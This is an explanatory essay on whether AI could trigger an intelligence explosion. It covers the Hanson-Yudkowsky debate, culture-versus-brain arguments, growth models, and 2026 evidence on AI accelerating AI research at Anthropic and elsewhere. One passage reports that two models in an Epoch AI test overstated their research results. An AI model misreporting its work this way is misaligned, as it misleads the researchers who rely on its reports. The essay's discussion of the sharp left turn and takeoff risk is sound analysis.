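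In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. In 2008 Hanson debated how fast it might happen with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts. "Foom" is their word for a huge jump in one AI's abilities within weeks or hours.

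Yudkowsky's theory separates the thing that makes improvements from the things it improves. Natural selection improved cats, but the better cats did not change how selection worked. Only a few innovations did, such as sex, which let selection combine useful genes from different parents. Similarly, people invent ploughs and engines, and each invention makes others possible, but the inventors' brains have the same structure as those of the first farmers. Yudkowsky grants that writing and science changed history, but he thinks their effect on the brain was "comparatively shallow", because training can't turn an arbitrary person into Einstein and a chimpanzee would gain nothing from advice to test its ideas by experiment.

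In the idea equation, this means A rose greatly while g, the productivity of each mind, rose much less. An AI that could rewrite its own program would raise g directly, and a higher g would help it find further ways to raise g. Yudkowsky therefore refuses to extend past growth curves to such a machine. He would extend them to a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, because people would still have much the same brains. He could believe that the drugs would shorten the economy's doubling time to about seven years.

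Some of the evidence on records fits his view. New libraries in the United States raised local patenting only modestly. But that is the effect of one more library in a country already full of books. The effect of having writing at all could be far larger.

### Hanson's test against history

Hanson replied that the theory's predictions about the past fail. If changes to whatever does the improving matter most, growth should have sped up most when human culture began, and next most with writing and science. But by his estimates, farming and industry each raised the growth rate by about as much as the arrival of humans had. He also looked at five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 600 million years ago, and found that at most two of them changed how selection works.

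Hanson proposed other causes for the human speed-ups. He argued that writing could not have caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote hardly helped farmers. He thinks people settled down once they had learned enough about plants and animals to live off those near one place. His case against writing is even stronger than he realized, because he placed writing and farming at roughly the same time, but farming came thousands of years earlier.

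As for industry, he argued that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places but was not much use by itself. He guesses that industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough. The effects of cheap postage and the boycott of German scientists show that contact between specialists matters. But nobody has shown that a critical size exists, and China had a large economy with dense regions for centuries yet was not the first to industrialize.

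Yudkowsky admitted that he had not thought of farming when considering major innovations, but he explained how it fitted his theory. Farming replaced well-fed hunters with perhaps a hundred times as many badly fed farmers, so many more brains were at work. Tax collectors took the farmers' surplus, which supported governments, cities and specialists. People in the cities then invented writing.

He also objected to measuring progress by population. Suppose a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but needs 10% more food. It will replace the old kind, and if the supply of rabbits is fixed, there will be fewer wolves. Human inventions can work the same way. Better weapons, for example, may be an advance in technology without enabling the land to feed more people.

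Yudkowsky concedes a good deal in his answer about farming. If farming mattered because it multiplied brains and fed specialists, then history sped up because there were more people and a larger share of them were free to invent, without any change to the brain. That is much the same as Kremer's explanation combined with Childe's. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change to the improver to cause a speed-up if such changes had not caused the earlier ones. Yudkowsky replied that too many unknown factors lie between a better improver and visible growth, and that he used his theory only for easy questions, such as whether AI progress is likely to be smooth.

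This reply protects the theory from Hanson's test, but it also means that human history can neither refute the theory nor give it much support, because no earlier inventor could redesign a brain.

### Would one project pull ahead?

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson used the example of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They understood the future of computing better than almost anyone, yet they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the answer depended on how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its next round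 of work. Engelbart's tools helped his team but did not make its members more intelligent.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, gives Hanson a slight lead. Yudkowsky had expected AI programs to differ so much that an improvement to one would rarely help another. But most developers adopted the same basic design, the transformer, and improvements to it help with speech, images and text. He had also expected clever algorithms to matter much more than computing power, and guessed that a desktop computer from 1996 might be enough to run a mind as capable as a person's. From 2012 onwards, progress depended heavily on using more computing power. Yudkowsky better predicted which kind of AI would succeed. He dismissed Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts that Hanson found promising, and expected AI to arrive before computer simulations of scanned human brains.

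The points Hanson won suggest that gains in AI spread widely, at least while people make them and publish or copy them. These points are weaker evidence about an AI that does its own research, because its owners could keep the results secret.

### What the growth of hominid brains shows

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restates the dispute as a question about returns, asking how large the next improvement is when a mind uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. He compares this with a nuclear reaction, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if it leads to fewer. An AI might similarly stall, gradually speed up the world economy, or set off an intelligence explosion.

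The speed of growth depends on the delay between rounds as well as the size of each gain. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 others, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because the reaction relied on the small share of neutrons that atoms release after a delay. If immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, a round of improvement takes less time when it involves rewriting a program than when it requires building a chip factory.

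Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns are large comes from human evolution. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the last, evolution should have slowed down. But it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. On common dates for the fossils, each step took roughly two million years. He argues that if a process as clumsy as natural selection could keep making progress, intelligent designers should do better, especially if each success makes them more intelligent.

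Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. Brains use a lot of energy, so a species whose brains become more efficient can either do the same thinking with a smaller brain or grow a larger one and think more. Similarly, when light bulbs become cheaper to run, people who already have enough light spend less, while those who want more may end up spending more. Human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the extra thinking must have been worth the extra energy. He admits that this reveals little about how large the returns were.

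The argument counts against the view that intelligence always becomes exponentially harder to improve. It is much weaker evidence that better brains alone caused the takeoff. In Muthukrishna and Henrich's theory, larger brains are useful because there is more to learn from other people. Further increases in brain size could then have kept bringing large benefits because knowledge was accumulating, not because intelligence is easy to increase. Brain size also peaked long before growth became fast.

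### Intelligence as a property of civilization

François Chollet, who created the AI programming tool Keras, gives culture most of the credit. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) quotes Chollet's essay at length. Chollet asks readers to imagine a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would have grown up without books and probably with a language of fewer than 5,000 words. That person could not have achieved what a gifted person can today. He concludes that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves." In his view, that system has been improving itself for thousands of years through people, books, mathematics and computers. He thinks AI will join it but will not suddenly outrun it.

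The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in a 2021 *New Yorker* article. *Until Its Time Comes* quotes his claim that self-improvement happens in civilization as a whole, not in individuals. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, reports Chiang's view that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions.

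Chollet adds that science advances at a steady pace even though it builds on its own results. He has some support from the finding that productivity has risen by about the same amount each year since the Second World War. But as Yudkowsky points out, growth has clearly accelerated over ten thousand years.

Yudkowsky's best objection is that a chimpanzee raised among books does not become a scientist, so the brain must matter as well as its surroundings. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017. It started with none of the knowledge that human players had built up over many generations, and after playing against itself for three days it surpassed them all. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without an inherited culture. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world, whereas testing a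 drug requires waiting for patients to respond.

He also describes a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, won against thousands of people who chose their moves together online with the help of four chess masters. This suggests that λ in the idea equation can be very low, because people are bad at combining their thoughts on a single problem. But Kasparov had studied a vast record of other people's games, so his win does not show that an individual brain beats culture.

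### Did AI already have its cultural takeoff?

Some AI safety researchers predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve in many areas at once while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. They often compare this to humans, who evolved slowly for millions of years and then transformed the world within a few thousand. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the human jump had a cause that does not apply to AI.

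An animal learns throughout its life, but most of what it learns is lost when it dies. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Evolution updates genes once in that time. Even if people pass on one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. On this account, humans took off when they began to pass on more of what each generation had learned.

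AI developers do not waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than splitting it among millions of tiny ones. The model also learns from what people have already written. Pope concludes that AI has no similar gain to make by ending such waste. He still thinks AI could take off quickly if it did AI research or gathered its own training data, but he expects a smaller jump than humans made.

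The estimate of 100,000 is only illustrative, because changes in a brain are not comparable to changes in a species' genes. The account of human history is also incomplete. Young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their elders, so passing on some knowledge cannot be enough to explain why humans took off. Humans may have crossed a threshold, such as the point in Henrich's model where a group gains skills faster than it loses them. If so, AI could also have thresholds.

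A reader commenting on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* suggests that an AI that became good enough at judging evidence might suddenly learn far more from the same internet text, much as people learned more from their culture after the scientific revolution. AI had also probably not yet gained everything that humans gained from culture. When Pope wrote the post, a chatbot usually lost what it had worked out in one conversation by the next, which is closer to how animals learn than to how a culture builds up knowledge.

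The culture-first position faces a further difficulty because AIs could form a civilization of their own. If human intelligence lies mostly in the number of people and what they share, a large population of AIs with shared records would have the same advantage. Raising and educating an engineer takes more than twenty years, whereas people can copy a trained AI as fast as they can supply computers to run it, and every copy starts with everything the original had learned. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of Einsteins who can read one another's minds. He suggests that humans, who have to explain everything in words, may have achieved only a small part of what sharing knowledge makes possible.

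He also gives the counterargument that going from no shared knowledge to a little may have brought most of the benefit, so perfect sharing would add much less. In reply, he suggests that printing brought larger returns than writing or speech had, but the studies of early printing give this little support.

A civilization of copies would have other weaknesses. Minds that think alike tend to try the same things, as the fully connected groups did in Derex and Boyd's experiment, and this lowers λ. AIs that needed new materials, drugs or machines would also have to wait for experiments and construction. These limits would slow the civilization's growth, but they give little reason to think it would grow only as fast as a human one.

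### What each cause would mean for an AI takeoff

Each proposed cause of the human acceleration has a counterpart in AI. Each prediction below assumes that its cause was the main one. Most are inferences from how that cause worked in the past, and a real takeoff could combine several causes.

| Main cause of past acceleration | Counterpart in AI | How sudden? | How local? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
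| Larger population | People run more copies of trained AIs | Gradual if computers are scarce, abrupt if many are already available | Spread among everyone who owns large numbers of computers | As fast as people can add computers, less whatever the copies waste on duplicated work |
| Communication | AIs pass on what they learn exactly and at once | Abrupt when this first works well | Worldwide if systems are compatible, otherwise within one company | A large gain that then levels off, and may shrink if all the AIs think alike |
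| Recorded memory | AIs learn from human records and save their own discoveries | Mostly gradual, because training already uses human records | Widespread, because many of the records are public | A limited gain, because forgetting cannot fall below zero |
| Surplus | AI does other work and frees people and money for research | Gradual, as AI takes over one task after another | Across the whole economy | At most 20 times the research effort if the share of workers in research rises from 5% to 100% |
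| Natural selection for better brains | AI redesigns itself without waiting for generations to pass | Abrupt once an AI is good enough to improve itself | Possibly a single project | Weeks or less if each improvement makes the next one easier, otherwise it stalls |

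## Growth models in which AI does the inventing

Since the demographic transition, better technology has made people richer without giving the world more inventors. AI could restore the feedback loop between invention and growth, because people can build more computers whatever happens to birth rates. If programs can do research as well as people do, people can spend their higher incomes on more computers to run them, and the ideas the programs find can raise incomes further.

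In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asks whether this would make gross world product grow by more than 30% a year, which he calls explosive growth. At 30%, the world economy would double every 2.6 years, compared with about every 23 years at 3%.

His account of the past is close to Kremer's, but in his, extra output also leads to more tools. Once extra output stopped leading to more workers, tools and technology weren't enough by themselves to speed growth up, so income per person in the richest countries settled into growing about 2% a year. With AI that can replace workers, extra output could increase labour again.

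The formula for a Malthusian economy shows when this loop would accelerate. Let K be the stock of machines, including the computers that AI runs on, and suppose that machines do all the work, including research. Output is A·K^α, where α is below 1 because land, energy and materials are limited. If people reinvest a fixed share of output, machines increase roughly in step with it, as population once did. K can then take the place of population:

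growth rate of machines ∝ K^(λ − (1−α)(1−φ))

Growth accelerates if the exponent is above zero. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and φ is −2, so researchers duplicate much of each other's work and ideas get much harder to find. The exponent is then −0.5 if α is two-thirds, Kremer's value for farming societies, and growth slows, but raising α to 0.9 makes the exponent 0.2 and growth accelerates. Landowners receive a much smaller share of income in an industrial economy than in a farming one, so the higher value of α may be more accurate, at least until energy or materials run short.

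Davidson also thinks someone who trusts no particular theory should hesitate to rule out explosive growth, because growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Most experts disagree. In the most comprehensive survey he found, they expected income per person to grow by about 2.1% a year until 2100 and thought an average above 5% very unlikely. But the survey's organizers had shown them only twentieth-century growth rates and told them nothing about AI. Davidson concludes that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible. Stagnation could follow if ideas keep getting harder to find while slower population growth limits the number of new researchers.

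### If some tasks still need people

The loop is weaker if machines can do most tasks but not all. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). When people need several things together, making one very cheap doesn't make the others plentiful, so growth depends mostly on whatever is essential and hard to improve. Farming, for example, became far more productive in the past two centuries, but people spent the savings on other things, and farming is now a small part of rich economies.

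Suppose people currently spend a share u of their working time on tasks AI can't do, and AI does the other tasks k times as fast. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, the whole job goes 1/(u + (1−u)/k) times as fast.

| Share of work AI can't do | AI does the rest 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
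| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

The limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. If the share of tasks left to people halves every ten years, the limit doubles every ten years, so it grows exponentially at about 7% a year. Aghion and his co-authors show that automation can continue this way indefinitely and produce only steady growth. The limit disappears if the last task is automated too, and in some of their models output then reaches infinity in a finite time.

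AI research has its own version of this problem. Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, considers a job in which half the time goes on work other than coding. If that other work can't be reduced, faster coding can at most double what gets done. Researchers can partly escape this limit by using faster coding to test more ideas, instead of thinking longer about which ones to test. But many of the extra ideas will be worse, so this helps less than speeding up the whole job.

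### Better software on the same computers

AI research might also accelerate without any new computers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers of a given ability a fixed amount of hardware can run. If H is the amount of hardware, the number of researchers is A·H. Putting this into the idea equation gives:

dA/dt = g·(A·H)^λ·A^φ = g·H^λ·A^(λ+φ)

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of g·H^λ·A^(λ+φ−1). With H fixed, growth speeds up if λ + φ is above 1, stays constant if it equals 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The scale of A is less arbitrary here than in economic history, because the number of researchers the computers can run determines it.

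Suppose that λ is 0.8 and φ is 0.3, so the sum is 1.1. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7%, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time:

1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + … = 1/(1 − 0.933) ≈ 15 times the first doubling

If the sum is 0.9 instead, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. The table gives the total time as a multiple of the first doubling time.

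| Total improvement | λ + φ = 1.1 | λ + φ = 1 | λ + φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 7.5 | 10 | 14 |
| 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 11 | 20 | 42 |
| 30 doublings (about a billion-fold) | 13 | 30 | 98 |
| infinitely many | 15 | never | never |

If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold improvement takes a little under four years with a sum of 1.1 and seven years with a sum of 0.9. The difference becomes enormous only later, when software may already run on close to the minimum computing power that a mind of that ability needs, which is unknown.

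Progress can still surge when λ and φ add up to less than 1. If λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.3, and AI suddenly gives a company 100 times as many researchers, progress at first becomes 100^0.6, or about 16, times as fast. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, but the pace would return to its starting point only after about forty doublings.

Researchers can estimate whether λ + φ exceeds 1 without measuring λ and φ separately. When technology grows steadily, its growth rate is λ/(1−φ) times that of research effort, and for φ below 1 this ratio exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ does. The condition therefore holds if software has been improving faster than research effort has grown. On the figures used for the earlier estimates of φ, the ratio is well above 1 for computer chips and below 1 for American productivity. For AI software, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2, with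 a range from 0.4 to 3.6, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). The first example above corresponds to a ratio of 1.14. The evidence is compatible with an explosion in software but too weak to predict one.

### Will experiments run short of computing power?

An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. More researchers on the same hardware would have to share the computers available for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

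software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Doubling both researchers and computing power for experiments doubles progress, while doubling researchers alone raises it by 46%. If computing power is fixed, λ for researchers is 0.55, so growth speeds up only if φ is above 0.45. If φ is 0.3, λ + φ is 0.85, which is below 1, and progress slows.

But better software can also reduce the computing power an experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency lets researchers run twice as many useful experiments, computing power for experiments effectively grows along with the number of researchers, and the sum rises to 1.3. The sum is 1 if each doubling cuts the computing power an experiment needs by about a fifth.

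The dispute is therefore largely about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Many methods that help small models also help large ones, and a more capable researcher wastes fewer tests on bad ideas. Other methods show their value only at full scale, and those experiments get more expensive as the largest models grow. The formula may also overstate how well labour can replace computers. It assumes that enough extra researchers can make up for any shortage of computers, but researchers without any computers could not find out which of their ideas worked.

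### Copies, shared libraries and teams

People can copy a trained AI far faster than they can educate a scientist, but the copies tend to have the same ideas, which lowers λ. Running a researcher faster avoids this problem. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much valuable work done as one person, but someone who could think, read and type ten times as fast might.

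Evidence about teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, suggests that λ depends heavily on the task. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a system in which one agent divides up a research question and others search for parts of the answer in parallel. The system did 90% better than a single agent on the company's own test. But such systems process about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, so much of the gain may come from using more computing power.

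In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single AI agents with teams that had the same computing budget. Teams with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts. On a planning task, where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Agents in the teams had to use part of their budget to tell one another what they had done.

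Formal mathematics is close to the ideal task for a team of AI agents. Proofs are written in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step, so one agent can use another's theorem without trusting that agent or repeating its work. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. They produced 13 million lines of code and proved more than 30,000 intermediate theorems, about 29,500 of which they used in the final proof. Lean's main community library, which took experts years to write, has about 2.1 million lines, though line counts are a rough measure of mathematical content.

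In October the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had taken 24 days to produce a checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Agents can build on these libraries as people built on written records, and the libraries also remove copying errors. But in both projects the agents had a human proof to follow and a checker that could reject a bad step at once. A team looking for a better way to train AI has neither. If its members share every early result, they may all pursue the same idea, as the fully connected groups did in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

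AI companies' reinvested revenue takes the place of the surplus that once fed specialists. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes how these companies sell access to their models and spend the money on more computing power. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold.

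Two companies, each growing at a steady exponential rate, could produce this apparent acceleration. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total grew faster, even if neither company's growth rate changed. Hanson's model of farming overtaking hunting works the same way. The acceleration will last only if companies can keep growing this fast once they are large, and if chip factories and power stations can keep up with their spending.

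### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

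The figure is uncertain. The pace was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

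Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If each contributed half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, researchers have to find better methods three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for two to three times. She then assumes that labour and experiments contribute equally to finding methods, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about 10 times.

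Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times. This agrees with Cotra's estimate, but the agreement is weak evidence because people are poor judges of their own productivity and her estimate depends on her assumption about experiments. If Anthropic also gave its researchers more computers, a smaller gain in labour would explain the same progress.

Tadepalli argues that this is likely. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, but a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to buy more computing power for experiments too. He calculates that accounting for this extra computing power cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. His calculation relies on Anthropic's incentives, not on a record of what it bought. AI would also still be an indirect cause, because it made the extra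 computers worth buying. But if he is right, the loop depends partly on hardware, and a shortage of chips would slow it down.

Progress can also speed up for a time without a feedback loop. Epoch AI, a research group, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this raises the pace once, as a new medium for recording ideas does.

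In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. On November 29 *The News International* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. These accounts could both be true, because if ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon lists the thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not yet reached.

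Direct tests show that agents are much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to try. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the published method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

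The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a related test in which agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers and one training method are a small sample, and models have improved since. The results are still consistent with faster coding helping researchers greatly while people choose most of the research directions.

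An explosion in software also requires AI to keep getting better at improving AI. The startup Weco let one agent rewrite another agent's code for eight days without supervision. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), this produced seven successive improvements, which also helped on tasks the agent had not seen. But nobody had shown that the improved agent was better at making the next improvement. If it wasn't, its gains would not make further gains easier.

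### Forecasts for 2027 and later

METR's estimate led several forecasters to expect faster progress. Among them were Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they inferred that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026.

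All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could hire the best people in the world. Their simpler methods give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if AI currently speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, and a later date if they also assume that the factor was only 1.2 in May. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

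These forecasts depend heavily on one report, and most of its key evidence is secret. The group's record also gives some reason for caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their August forecasts then erred the other way, predicting slower progress than occurred.

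Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who had defended a smoothly accelerating curve against Garfinkel, also expects very rapid progress soon. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would lead to AI better than any human expert before 2029. The two sides therefore disagree less about the next few years than their main dates suggest.
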